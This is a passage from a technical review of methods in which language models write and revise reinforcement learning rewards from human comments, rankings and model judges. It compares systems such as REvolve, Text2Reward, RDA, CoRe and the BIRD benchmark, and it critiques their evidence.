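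Hazra and Sygkounas suspect the cause is the policy's vision network, which sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars. The reward may also have contributed. Its code sets a penalty of 100 for a collision and 10 for driving slower than 4.5 metres per second, but then clips the total reward to between −1 and 1. A car that brakes to below that speed for an obstacle therefore loses as much on that time step as a car that hits it. The crash still loses more reward overall because it ends the episode, so the car can't earn any more.

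### From a ticked box to a line of code

REvolve's evaluators ticked boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were satisfactory or needed improvement, rather than writing free-form comments. A template then turned the ticks into sentences for the prompt.

In one published example, the evaluators approved of a car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and turns but criticised its steering as not smooth. GPT-4 responded by changing one term. Here s is the standard deviation of the last four steering commands, and t is a constant:

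```
before:  exp(-t * s / 0.1)
after:   exp(-t * (s / 0.1)**2)
```

GPT-4 wrote that squaring would tolerate small corrections, punish large swings and give the agent a clearer incentive to improve. The first two claims are correct. With t = 1, squaring raises the bonus for slight wobbling (s = 0.05) from 0.61 to 0.78 and lowers that for heavy swerving (s = 0.2) from 0.14 to 0.02.

The third claim depends on how badly the car was driving. For a car that swerves even more, reducing s from 0.3 to 0.25 raised the bonus by 0.03 before the revision but raises it by only 0.002 afterward, so the car has almost no incentive to improve gradually. A ticked box doesn't show how much the car swerved or whether it swerved on bends or straight roads. The best driving reward at the end of the search used the unsquared form.

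### Text2Reward: comments in a person's own words

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses free-form written comments from people. GPT-4 writes one reward program from a description of the task and the environment, and an agent trains on it. A person then watches a video of the result, looks at the learning curve and types a comment. GPT-4 next receives the program, a description of what the robot did and the comment, with an instruction to reconsider which steps are missing or wrong. The person never has to read any code, unlike in Eureka's experiment with comments.

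Written comments can clarify what the person wants, for example by telling a robot that opens a cabinet to use the handle instead of the edge of the door. They can also break a task that is too hard to learn all at once into steps, so that "clean up the desk" becomes picking up the items and putting them in a drawer.

The clearest example of the first kind involves a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to lie down. The instruction didn't specify which way up, and under the first policy the ant lay the wrong way. The user wrote that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the ant trained on the new version lay the way the user wanted.

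A reward for keeping the torso low pays the same whichever side faces the floor. To fix this, the code needs something like the following term (invented for illustration), where x and y are two of the four numbers that describe the torso's orientation:

```python
up = 1 - 2 * (x**2 + y**2)    # 1 when upright, -1 on its back
```

Adding this term to the reward makes the ant lie on its belly, and subtracting it makes the ant lie on its back. The correct sign depends on what the comment means. Taken literally, the comment contradicts itself, because an ant with its top down has its bottom up. GPT-4 interpreted it correctly anyway, but a ranking of two videos would have shown unambiguously which posture the user preferred.

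In the second experiment, a robot arm had to place one cube on top of another and let go. GPT-4 wrote three rewards from the task description alone and three with an example reward from another task in the prompt. Neither approach solved the task reliably at first. After two rounds of comments, the success rate for the rewards written with an example rose from zero to nearly 100 per cent, while the others improved much less.

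Xie and colleagues conclude that comments help less if the first program is poor. In their analysis of other tasks, programs written with an example tend to divide a task into stages, such as approaching, grasping and lifting, while the others tend to add all the terms together. This may explain why comments help less, since a comment about a missing stage is easier to act on if the code already has stages.

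The researchers wrote all the comments themselves, based only on the videos and learning curves. Because they knew how reward functions work, they probably described problems more usefully than most people would. The experiment also did not test whether GPT-4 would improve its code by revising it without a comment, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts.

### Turning comments into labels

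*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) tested comments from people outside the research team. Its method uses a language model to interpret comments but not to write reward code. The language model receives a comment, the agent's trajectory and the positions of landmarks. It first classifies the comment as judging something the agent did or suggesting something new. It then labels individual states as good or bad, and a reward model learns from the labels.

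In the main experiment, an agent had to follow a particular path on a 5-by-10 grid in ten steps, moving only up or right. The 26 participants, mostly university students, could see the correct path, but the agent could not. Pictures of furniture served as landmarks. At the start, the agent gave every square a 50 per cent chance of being on the path. One good label raised this to 75 per cent, and one bad label lowered it to 25 per cent. The agent then took the route with the best total, and the participant commented again, four times in all.

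Many comments were useless to the language model, GPT-4o. One participant told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, but the agent was trying to find out where both were. Other comments referred to earlier attempts that were not in the prompt. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore gave some participants a short list of instructions to judge each attempt by itself, identify squares by step number or nearby furniture, and avoid mentioning the path or giving directions such as "turn right". In a typical comment written with these instructions, the participant approved the first two steps and told the agent to go above the clock.

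The researchers compared comments with plain preferences, where participants saw two routes and picked the better one. After four rounds, the results were as follows:

- Comments written without instructions worked no better than preferences (p = 0.55).
- Comments written with instructions led to significantly fewer wrong steps than preferences (p = 0.002).
- The agent followed the whole path correctly in 25.5 per cent of the experiments that used comments with instructions. It never did so with preferences or with comments written without instructions.

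Each participant contributed several experiments, and the statistical test treated them as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The failure of preferences to produce a perfect path was also almost inevitable. Each choice between two routes provides at most one bit of information, so four choices have only 16 possible outcomes, while the grid has several hundred possible paths. The comments averaged 17 words and often mentioned several squares. They also took more effort than picking a route, and the experiment matched the number of interactions but not the time people spent on them.

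The labels were only moderately accurate. With instructions, 70.6 per cent of the labels derived from comments were correct, compared with 63.7 per cent of those derived from preferences. The preference method crudely applied each choice to every square where the two routes differed, so even a correct choice produced some wrong labels.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's Cube, using ten comments or ten comparisons for each. Comments worked better on both. On the cube, the agent trained with comments learned to make an orange X on the front face, while the one trained with comparisons did not improve meaningfully. Learning from comparisons normally uses hundreds of them, so these results show an advantage for comments when feedback is scarce, but not whether it would hold with more feedback.

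### Rankings and comments compared

People can only rank behaviours that already exist, so if none of the 16 cars steers smoothly, the top rating goes to a car that steers badly. In a comment, they can ask for something that no policy has done yet. On the grid, one comment written with instructions reduced wrong steps by 42 per cent. This was better than giving the agent the correct label for every square it had visited, because people could direct it to squares it had not tried.

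*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, describes preferences as the most compressed form of verbal feedback, since they reduce a judgment to a single number. A written comment contains more information, but that information can be wrong. Suppose a robot arm keeps dropping a cube, and a person writes that its grip is too weak. The actual cause might be that the reward increases with the cube's height whether or not the arm is holding it, so the arm throws the cube into the air. A language model that follows the comment would add a reward for gripping firmly, and the arm might learn to squeeze the cube before throwing it. A person ranking videos of the arm would not need to know the cause. They would rank a policy that held on to the cube above the others, if there was one.

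The model can also make this mistake on its own. Tayal and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems that correct their own work, where a model may receive an accurate error report and still misidentify the cause.

Rankings are also easier to combine than comments. If one evaluator in ten picks the wrong car, the other nine largely cancel the error in the Elo rating. Comments from different people often have little in common. For the same routes on the grid, the labels derived from two participants' comments overlapped by only 10 per cent on average, or 22 per cent with instructions. REvolve's checkboxes avoid this problem because everyone chooses from the same list, but evaluators can't use them to report a problem that isn't listed.

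Comparing several models' interpretations of a comment can catch misreadings. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave the same comments to five language models. Labels were correct 84 per cent of the time when all five models produced them, and 43 per cent when only one did. This would not help with the dropped cube, because the person's comment about the grip would be wrong even if all five models interpreted it correctly.

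REvolve could in principle make up for such errors, since a program based on a mistaken remark would get a low rating and drop out. Hazra and Sygkounas did not test this. They also never ran the search with only ratings or only remarks, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to their results.

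## Gran Turismo and RDA: models that watch video and judge behaviour

ICPL and REvolve needed people to watch a new batch of videos after every round of training. In the Gran Turismo system and RDA, a vision-language model (VLM) does most of the watching. A person comments only on the winning policy in the Gran Turismo system, and RDA runs its whole search without human judgments.

### A racing agent from one sentence

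In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained racing agents for Gran Turismo 7 from a single instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The search had no task score because nobody has a formula for good sportsmanship. The team compared its agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained on a reward that experts and game designers had refined over time.

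Each round of the search has six steps:

1. GPT-4o describes some reward components in words, then writes code for them and gives each a weight. It receives a commented list of the available variables but not the game's code. It produces ten rewards in this way.
2. A filter keeps five of the ten. It computes each reward's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, using the preferences collected in earlier rounds in place of a person's ranking.
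3. One agent trains under each of the five rewards, for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents. The system cuts the first lap or the first three minutes of each race, whichever is shorter, into 15-second clips. GPT-4.1 receives a clip of each agent, together with frame-by-frame readings from the game, and describes and compares what the two do. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent, with no option to declare a tie.
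5. A Bradley–Terry model turns the ten choices into a ranking. Since every agent meets every other exactly once, this gives the same order as counting wins.
6. A person, in this case one of the researchers, comments on the winner. The next prompt contains the comment, the winning code and the values of its components during training.

After four rounds, the final reward trains a new agent for the full time, which takes about ten days.

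The filter probably contributed little. It had no preferences to work with in the first round and only 30 by the fourth. When the team tested the coefficient on all 400 preferences from their experiments, it needed about 100 before it predicted the better agent comfortably more often than chance.

### Results against GT Sophy

The team ran the full search and two variants ten times each. The first variant produced only one reward per round, so it had nothing to compare and relied on the person's comments, much like Text2Reward. The second kept the comparisons but replaced the person's comments with a language model's summary of how the agent drove.

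Each final agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Some agents had gained places through illegal shortcuts, so the researchers recorded how long each agent spent off the track and how long it touched other cars, as rough measures of sportsmanship. They counted an agent as finishing last if it exceeded the worst of five GT Sophy agents on either measure.

| Method | Searches within the limits | Searches that beat GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the leader |
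|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The full system can outdo years of expert work, but only three of its ten searches did. As with LEARN-Opt, a user without the researchers' measures could not tell which ones. The last column shows the best of ten searches for each automated method, so it overstates how well a typical search performs.

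The full system trained five agents per round, and the single-reward variant trained one. The differences between their results are small enough to be due to chance. Without human comments, the number of valid searches fell from ten to three, a drop too large to be due to chance.

The generated rewards differed less than the results they produced. All 200 rewards that GPT-4o wrote for the full system had terms for collisions, staying on the track and moving forward, and 91 per cent had one for smooth driving. GT Sophy's handwritten reward covers the same behaviours. The team could make nearly all the generated rewards correlate almost perfectly with the reward from the best search by adjusting only the weights. When they retrained agents on adjusted rewards from two of the poorer searches, one agent improved, and the other finished in better positions but collided more.

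The weights, which GPT-4o picked while writing the code, therefore seem to account for much of the difference between good and bad rewards. A description of a car's driving may show that it collides too often, but it doesn't show whether the collision penalty should be 5 or 50.

The team also asked for two driving styles that nobody had tried to train in the game before, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched the results judged that one search was enough for each. Such a system is most useful in cases like these, where no reward or score exists. But without a score, the team could not measure how close the agents came to the best possible driving.

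### RDA: scoring each part of the instruction

A humanoid robot that had to push a package to a target learned to throw it instead when trained with a reward from Eureka. The success rate was high because the package arrived, and nothing in Eureka's numerical feedback distinguished a throw from a push. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that the model revising a reward needs to see the behaviour. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 for every step of the search.

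GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks. The package instruction asks the robot to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. GPT-5 split this into seven subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the box. It then writes eight rewards (four for simpler tasks), using the subtasks to guide its choice of components.

After training, GPT-5 examines three runs of each policy. It receives the reward code, images from the run and the value of every reward component at each step. For each subtask, it describes what the robot did and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In one published run, two subtasks scored 1 and the other five scored 0.5, for an average of 0.64. The policy with the highest average over its three runs wins the round.

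In that run, the robot crouched and pushed the box with its upper body. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the box, in continuous contact. It then changed the reward to match, multiplying the term for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, moving the box now adds no reward. The search runs for five rounds, and in each round RDA can revise one subtask but keeps the number of subtasks the same.

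### What visual feedback added

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with a version of Eureka that also used GPT-5 and had the same amount of training. They measured success with each benchmark's own test, and alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how well the behaviour in videos followed the instruction. The table shows averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | 12 tabletop tasks: alignment | 12 tabletop tasks: success | 4 humanoid tasks: alignment | 4 humanoid tasks: success |
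|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Handwritten reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two systems did about equally well on the tabletop tasks, such as picking up an object or inserting a peg, where a policy has few ways to succeed while ignoring the instruction. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instruction much better but succeeded slightly less often.

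The package task shows why the success rate is not enough. RDA's policy already had a 100% success rate when its alignment was only 0.30. A search guided by success rate would have had nothing left to improve, but RDA continued and raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

To find out which parts of RDA mattered, the team added them to Eureka one at a time on two tasks. Starting each round from the previous best policy raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding GPT-5's analysis of the runs raised it to 0.82, and splitting the task into subtasks raised it to 0.84. The subtasks helped more with success, which rose from 0.83 to 1. The analysis produced most of the gain in alignment, but it combines images with the values of the reward components, so the experiment doesn't show how much the images alone contributed.

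The main weakness is that a VLM produced all the alignment ratings. RDA selects policies by a VLM's scores and Eureka selects them by success, so on the humanoid tasks each system did best on the kind of measure it used for selection. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the ratings instead of GPT-5 to reduce this bias, but they don't report checking the ratings against human judgements. Their description of the scale also can't be right, because they say they divided ratings of 1 to 5 by 5, which would make the lowest possible score 0.2, yet the handwritten reward scored 0.08 on the package task.

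### Labelling pairs to train a reward model

In both systems, the model judges finished policies to decide which reward program to keep. The agent still learns from rewards computed by code. In another group of methods, a model compares short stretches of behaviour while the agent is learning. Its choices train a reward model, as people's choices did for Christiano and colleagues. *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024) describes an early version.

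This approach can work within a single training run, whereas RDA needs 40 runs for a humanoid task. But it takes hundreds or thousands of labels, and each wrong label pushes the reward in the wrong direction. When a model judges finished policies instead, a wrong verdict at worst means keeping an inferior program.

Early in training, both attempts in a pair tend to fail and neither is clearly better. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced RL-SaLLM-F to address this problem. The language model also writes an imagined trajectory that comes closer to the goal, which gives the reward model a clear example to learn from.

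LAPP, by Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, doesn't use video either. GPT-4o receives numbers, such as a four-legged robot's speed, height and foot contacts, because the team found that models of the time understood video too poorly and responded too slowly. The prompt tells it to adjust its standards as training progresses, so that it favours standing over lying down at first and judges the finer points of the gait later. The agent's reward is the sum

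r = β · r_P + r_E

where r_P is the reward model's prediction, r_E is an ordinary reward function and β sets the balance between them. LAPP therefore adds to a written reward instead of replacing it. Its most striking result is a simulated four-legged robot that learned to do a backflip, which Jian and colleagues report that neither handwritten rewards nor rewards written by language models could teach.

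*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) combines a reward model with reward code. GPT-4.1 mini writes candidate programs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pairs of short videos. *CoRe* selects the program that agrees with the most comparison labels, which avoids a separate training run for each candidate. It also uses the labels to train a reward model on images to capture what the code misses. The agent receives the sum of the two rewards, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that neither can dominate.

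On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, CoRe succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 75.5 per cent for Eureka and 99.3 per cent for the benchmark's handwritten rewards. Combining the code with the reward model mattered most on the harder tasks. On the nail-hammering task, the code alone succeeded 54 per cent of the time, the reward model alone 49 per cent and both together 98 per cent. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

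### Cost and speed

On average, a full CoRe run took a little over two hours and cost 37 cents in model fees. It used about 500 labels for each robot-arm task. A person taking 15 seconds per comparison would need about two hours to provide them, and would have to be available throughout training because the agent keeps producing new behaviour to judge.

Model judges save less time when they judge finished policies. In the Gran Turismo search, agents trained for about two days, after which a person could watch five three-minute videos in 15 minutes. A model judge there mainly allows the search to continue at night without anyone on call.

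RDA would be harder to run with human judges because it asks for so much detail. In each round, the package search scores three runs of each of eight policies on seven subtasks. Over five rounds, that makes 840 scores, each with a written explanation. RDA is slow because its search takes between 240 and 360 GPU hours per humanoid task, not because of the judging.

### How often the labels are right

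The table shows how well model-generated labels did when researchers checked them. In the last row, from *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), an agent moved around a grid, and the better path was the one where it spent more time on a goal square.

| Labels | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo, readings and video | People's choices | 74.1% agreement |
| Gran Turismo, readings only | People's choices | 71.5% agreement |
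| Gran Turismo, video only | People's choices | 63.0% agreement |
| CoRe, video | Task completion | 51.5% correct, 15.0% wrong, 33.5% no preference |
| GPT-4.1 on a grid | True reward | 100 of 100 correct |

Only the Gran Turismo study compared its model's labels with human labels. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs of agents, and at least two people judged every pair. They agreed 78.5 per cent of the time, which Ma and colleagues treat as an upper limit for the model.

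The true limit on a judge's agreement with people is probably higher than 78.5 per cent, the rate at which people agree with each other. If each person independently picks the better agent with the same probability, that rate means each is right about 88 per cent of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them that often. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 was right about 82 per cent of the time with readings and video, and about 67 per cent with video alone.

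The model got most of its accuracy from the numerical readings, and adding video raised agreement by less than three percentage points. The people saw only the video. A judge of this kind would be much weaker without those readings, as when a camera films a real robot. The test also used partly trained agents, and differences between good policies are likely to be harder to detect.

On the grid, smaller open models did badly because they miscounted visits to the goal square. GPT-4.1 wrote a short Python program to count them, which is a good way to avoid errors. But if a program can calculate the preference, it could also supply the reward.

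CoRe's labels look better if we leave out the pairs on which the model expressed no preference, since 77 per cent of the rest were correct. But a label counted as correct if it favoured the video in which the task was closer to completion. Ni and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a robot that drives in a nail with the handle of a hammer. If one video showed that and the other showed a robot using the hammer properly but making less progress, a label favouring the first would have counted as correct. The check therefore doesn't test whether the labels reflect how people want the task done.

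Jian and colleagues developed LAPP's training formula by assuming that GPT-4o answers at random 15 per cent of the time, which would make about 7.5 per cent of its labels wrong. In doing so, they did not compare the labels with human ones.

### Shared blind spots

An agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors follow a pattern. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But if the judge and the model that wrote the reward make the same mistake about the task, more comparisons will only reinforce it.

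RDA is the most exposed to this problem, because GPT-5 writes the subtasks and the rewards and then scores the policies. Suppose a user asked for the simulated ant from the Text2Reward experiment to lie down, meaning on its belly, and GPT-5 interpreted this as lying on its back. GPT-5 would list that as a subtask, write a reward for it and give full marks to an ant on its back, all without consulting the user.

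A badly written reward component can also mislead the judge, because GPT-5 cites the component values to justify its scores. In the revised package reward, the "contact" score of each hand measures how close the hand is to the centre of the back of the box. Two hands pressed firmly against the box, each 20 cm from the centre, score only about 0.36, while a hand that hovers just short of the centre scores nearly 1. A judge that relied on these numbers would mark down the firm push. It could use the images to correct this, but in Gran Turismo they were the weaker source of information.

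Using models from different developers might reduce shared errors. CoRe uses an OpenAI model for the code and a Google model for the labels, but Ni and colleagues did not test the effect on shared errors. In the Gran Turismo system, both models came from OpenAI.

The Gran Turismo searches without human comments come closest to a test of the objection. Only three of ten stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track, although the same VLM still chose the winners. This fits the idea that models overlook faults a person would point out, but there is a simpler explanation. The language model that wrote the replacement summaries was prompted to describe the driving without judging it, so GPT-4o received descriptions instead of criticism.

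## BIRD: six methods compared and the value of summarised experience

The methods described so far were tested on different tasks, with different language models and amounts of training, so it is hard to tell from their published results which is best. REvolve beat Eureka at simulated driving and RDA beat Eureka with simulated humanoids, but neither result shows whether REvolve is better than RDA. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which tests different methods under the same conditions.

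BIRD treats each method as a list of settings for the same five-stage loop. For example, one setting determines whether a new policy starts from scratch or from the best earlier policy, and another whether a score or a vision-language model ranks the candidates. BIRD expresses 14 published methods this way, two of them in simplified form. Changing one setting of a method while keeping the rest fixed can then show what difference that setting makes.

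### Forty policies per search

The team compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Ten came from Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like opening a drawer or inserting a peg, and five from MuJoCo, which includes hopping and swimming robots. Four came from Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person, for instance by brushing their teeth. The last two, from HumanoidBench, were walking and crawling.

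Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight rewards and trained one policy on each reward, for a total of 40, except CARD, which writes one reward per round and trained only four policies. The team repeated every search ten times per task on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five times on the other two benchmarks.

| Method | What the prompt retains from earlier rounds | What ranks the candidates |
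|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The last round | Success or reference reward |
| R∗ | The last round | Success or reference reward |
| REvolve | Rewards from an archive | Success or reference reward |
| RF-Agent | Up to four ancestors in a search tree | Success or reference reward |
| CARD | The whole dialogue | Nothing |
| RDA | Four turns of dialogue | A vision-language model's rating |

(R∗ here is the name of a method, not the best reward function. It extends Eureka by moving terms from one reward to another and by adjusting the numbers in the code to fit comparisons made by programs that a language model wrote.)

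"Success or reference reward" means these methods ranked policies by success rate on Meta-World and by return under the handwritten reference reward elsewhere. The model writing the rewards never received the reference reward's code.

For Meta-World and MuJoCo, the team chose a modest learning algorithm with default settings because a stronger one solves several of the Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide differences between methods. Users of a stronger algorithm may therefore gain less from a better reward search.

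Running every method on equal terms also meant changing some of them. REvolve ran for five rounds of eight rewards instead of seven rounds of 16, with three islands instead of 13 and no human raters. The comparison therefore tests its evolutionary search but not its human feedback.

REvolve was still the strongest of the six, but most of the differences were small. Every method got the maximum score for balancing a pole, and the published methods had little room to improve on six of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the 20 tasks other than pole balancing, RDA, REvolve and RF-Agent each had the highest average on two, and Eureka on one. Two new methods from the BIRD team led on the other 13. If all eight methods were equally good, each would lead on two or three tasks by luck, so these counts don't show that any published method is better than another.

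CARD used about a tenth as much training as the others and did worse, but by less than that difference would suggest. The team takes this as a sign that trying more candidates in each round brings diminishing returns.

### What the reward writer knows about earlier attempts

Feedback from earlier rounds helps only if the first round leaves something to improve. One experiment tested this by giving Eureka 16 candidates per search and varying the number of rounds, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The number of rounds made no clear difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round did worst and more rounds did better.

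Eureka's prompt includes only the best reward from the last round. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2E* that the search can therefore get worse: if the best reward of round three is worse than the best of round two, round four still builds on round three. Their method keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives them to a language model in three roles: trying unfamiliar ideas, making cautious repairs and combining good rewards.

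On six Isaac Gym tasks, where a human-written reward scores 1, R2E averaged 2.49, RF-Agent 2.15, an automated REvolve 1.85 and Eureka 1.46. All four used the same language model. These gaps are larger than BIRD's results would suggest, but the tasks and models differ, and the researchers were comparing their own method with others.

A method can also carry forward conclusions instead of code. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), developed for robots that move through crowds, collects brief notes on what worked and adds them to later prompts. Its robots reached their goal 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for CARD and 86.7 per cent for Eureka. EvoNav also screens rewards against recorded trajectories before training, so the notes may not be the reason for its higher success rate.

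### CARD: a dialogue and a check before training

CARD (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*) keeps the whole conversation in the prompt, so the model has access to every earlier reward and its results. After each training run, the model receives the success rate and component values over the course of training, along with readings from the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns.

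From the second round on, CARD checks each new reward before training on it. It calculates what the reward would have given to stored trajectories from earlier rounds and compares the successes with the failures. For a trajectory τ of |τ| steps, the quantity it compares is

g(τ) = (1/|τ|) · Σ γ^t · r(sₜ, aₜ)

which is the discounted return divided by the number of steps. In the strict version, a reward passes if the lowest g among the successes is higher than the highest g among the failures. In practice, CARD measures how often successes score above failures and passes the reward if that share exceeds a threshold. A reward that fails goes back to the model with the share and two example trajectories, which saves a training run.

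Sun and colleagues divide by episode length because an episode often ends when the agent succeeds, so a failed attempt can collect more reward than a successful one just by lasting longer.

This choice means the check can pass a reward that teaches the wrong behaviour. Under the simpler version described earlier, which compares total returns, the reward that taught the robot arm to hover fails, because the lift earns 110 and the hover earns 200. Under CARD's actual formula, without discounting, the same reward passes, because the lift earns 1.83 per step (110 over 60 steps) and the hover earns 1 per step (200 over 200 steps). But the agent maximises the total, so it still learns to hover. This problem doesn't arise if all episodes have the same length, because averages and totals then give the same ranking.

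With GPT-4 writing the code, CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 simulated robot-arm tasks. In BIRD, CARD's check on rewards could work only on Meta-World, where the simulator reports success. On the other benchmarks, the check passed every reward.

### RF-Agent: a tree of earlier rewards

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RF-Agent* that Eureka and REvolve both lose track of how a poor reward became a good one. Their method stores every reward in a tree, with each revision as a child of the reward it came from. Each node contains the reward code, a written explanation of the idea behind it, the task score and the training feedback.

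To decide which reward to revise next, RF-Agent starts at the root and moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of

(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 · log(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + v)

Q reflects the scores of a reward and its descendants, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N counts visits, so the square root is larger for a child the search has rarely visited. The term v is a language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert policy, which helps early on, when all the task scores may be near zero. λ shrinks as the search goes on.

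Suppose a parent has ten visits. One child has a rescaled Q of 0.8 and six visits, and another has 0.5 and two visits. Leaving out v, a λ of 0.5 gives them scores of 1.25 and 1.27, so the search tries the weaker but less explored reward. With a λ of 0.1, the scores are 0.89 and 0.65, and the search returns to the stronger one.

The model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways, which differ in the history included in the prompt. It can change the reward's structure or its weights, using only that reward and its results. It can combine the reward with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree. It can work out from the reward's chain of ancestors what made the design better. Or it can be given rewards from other branches and told to write something different.

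Gao and colleagues report that RF-Agent outperformed earlier methods in their own tests on 17 tasks. It did not stand out in BIRD, where it had five rounds instead of its usual 11.

### MLREF: keeping the parts that worked

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep individual reward terms rather than whole programs. Their method maintains a pool of named modules, each with a description of its purpose and the code that computes it. For the cube, the pool might contain modules for nearness, grasping and lifting. The reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool:

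R(s, a) = w₁ · m₁(s, a) + … + w_K · m_K(s, a)

In each round, a language model writes an analysis of the earlier results, then adds, deletes, repairs or replaces modules in three parallel versions of the pool. MLREF merges the modules of versions that perform at least nearly as well as the best so far. If no version does, it returns to the previous pool, so later rounds don't build on a bad one.

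The weights combine the language model's assessment with a measurement of how closely each module's value followed the task score during training. This addresses the problem from Gran Turismo, where the weights seemed to matter more than the terms. But a correlation doesn't show that a module caused the improvement. In the cube task, a term for holding the gripper high would rise along with the success rate, because the gripper goes up whenever it lifts the cube. The term would get credit even if the arm could have learned just as well without it.

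With an equal training budget, MLREF scored 25.2 per cent higher than the better of Eureka and RF-Agent on seven tasks the paper groups as locomotion, and 6.6 per cent higher on ten two-handed tasks. The lead on the two-handed tasks depends on two of them, stacking blocks and lifting a pot. Across the other eight, MLREF averaged 0.73, about the same as RF-Agent and slightly below Eureka's 0.74.

Liu and colleagues also tested the system on three tasks with parts of it removed. The table shows the average task score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

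| Version | Ant | Stacking blocks | Opening a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MLREF | 12.47 (0.30) | 0.313 (0.244) | 0.987 (0.012) |
| No module pool | 11.51 (0.64) | 0.085 (0.040) | 0.988 (0.010) |
| No written analysis | 9.58 (0.55) | 0.057 (0.032) | 0.639 (0.401) |

The written analysis, which also covers the task itself before the first round, mattered more than the pool. Most of the pool's apparent benefit comes from the block-stacking task, where even the full system's results varied widely.

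### Thirty choices, four of which clearly helped

These systems differ in many ways at once, so a better result rarely shows which part produced it. BIRD therefore tested 30 design choices by adding them one at a time to Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever each applied, and running each version five times on nine tasks. A few choices involved two or three linked settings.

Each effect is the change in benchmark score divided by the standard deviation of the baseline methods' scores on that task. If the baselines average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a choice raises the average to 0.70, its effect is 0.5. This puts success rates and running distances on the same scale.

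Four choices clearly helped:

- **Summarised feedback.** The model received a condensed account of how the policies had done.
- **A four-turn history.** The prompt included four turns of the earlier exchange. BIRD counts Eureka's last round as two turns, so four turns probably cover two rounds.
- **Task success as fitness.** The search ranked candidates by whether they completed the task.
- **The checkpoint that peaks on its own reward.** Training pauses up to 20 times to evaluate the policy. This choice keeps the version with the highest return under the reward it trained on, instead of the last version.

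The first two suggest that a model benefits from knowing more than the latest result, but in a limited or condensed form. Adding dialogue history in general, as CARD does, was a separate choice and did not clearly help. The paper describes this setting only as feedback "in summarized form", so readers can't tell from it how to write a good summary. It does not specify whether a language model or a fixed template condensed the feedback, how long the summaries were or what they left out. ICPL's own experiments also left unclear which parts of its history were useful.

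The benefit of ranking by task success is unsurprising, since the benchmarks grade policies by the same measure or a similar one.

The checkpoint choice needs no score or judge, which makes it easy to adopt. It protects against a policy that gets worse late in training, but not against a bad reward. With the hovering reward, it would keep a checkpoint where the arm hovers rather than one where it lifts the cube.

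The other 26 choices included several ideas that published methods depend on, such as feedback on individual reward components, islands, a larger population and starting from the best earlier policy. Building on the best reward from any round, which would fix the problem that Chang and colleagues describe, did not clearly help either. Some of these choices may still help under other conditions. The experiment covered only nine tasks, and the published methods had little room to improve on at least three of them (reaching and the two window tasks). It also could not detect choices that work only in combination.

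With 30 tests at the usual 95 per cent level, about one choice would look clearly helpful by chance even if none made any difference. Four choices looked clearly helpful, which is more than expected by chance, but one of them could still be a false positive.

### ERA-U and ERA-S

The team then tried to improve on RDA. They tested 24 versions on four Meta-World tasks, adding and removing features in four waves. A vision-language model ranked the candidates within each search, while the team used the success rate to compare versions. The table shows some of the results as differences from RDA's success rate, which is measured from 0 to 1.

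| Version | Difference from RDA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds instead of five | −0.13 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
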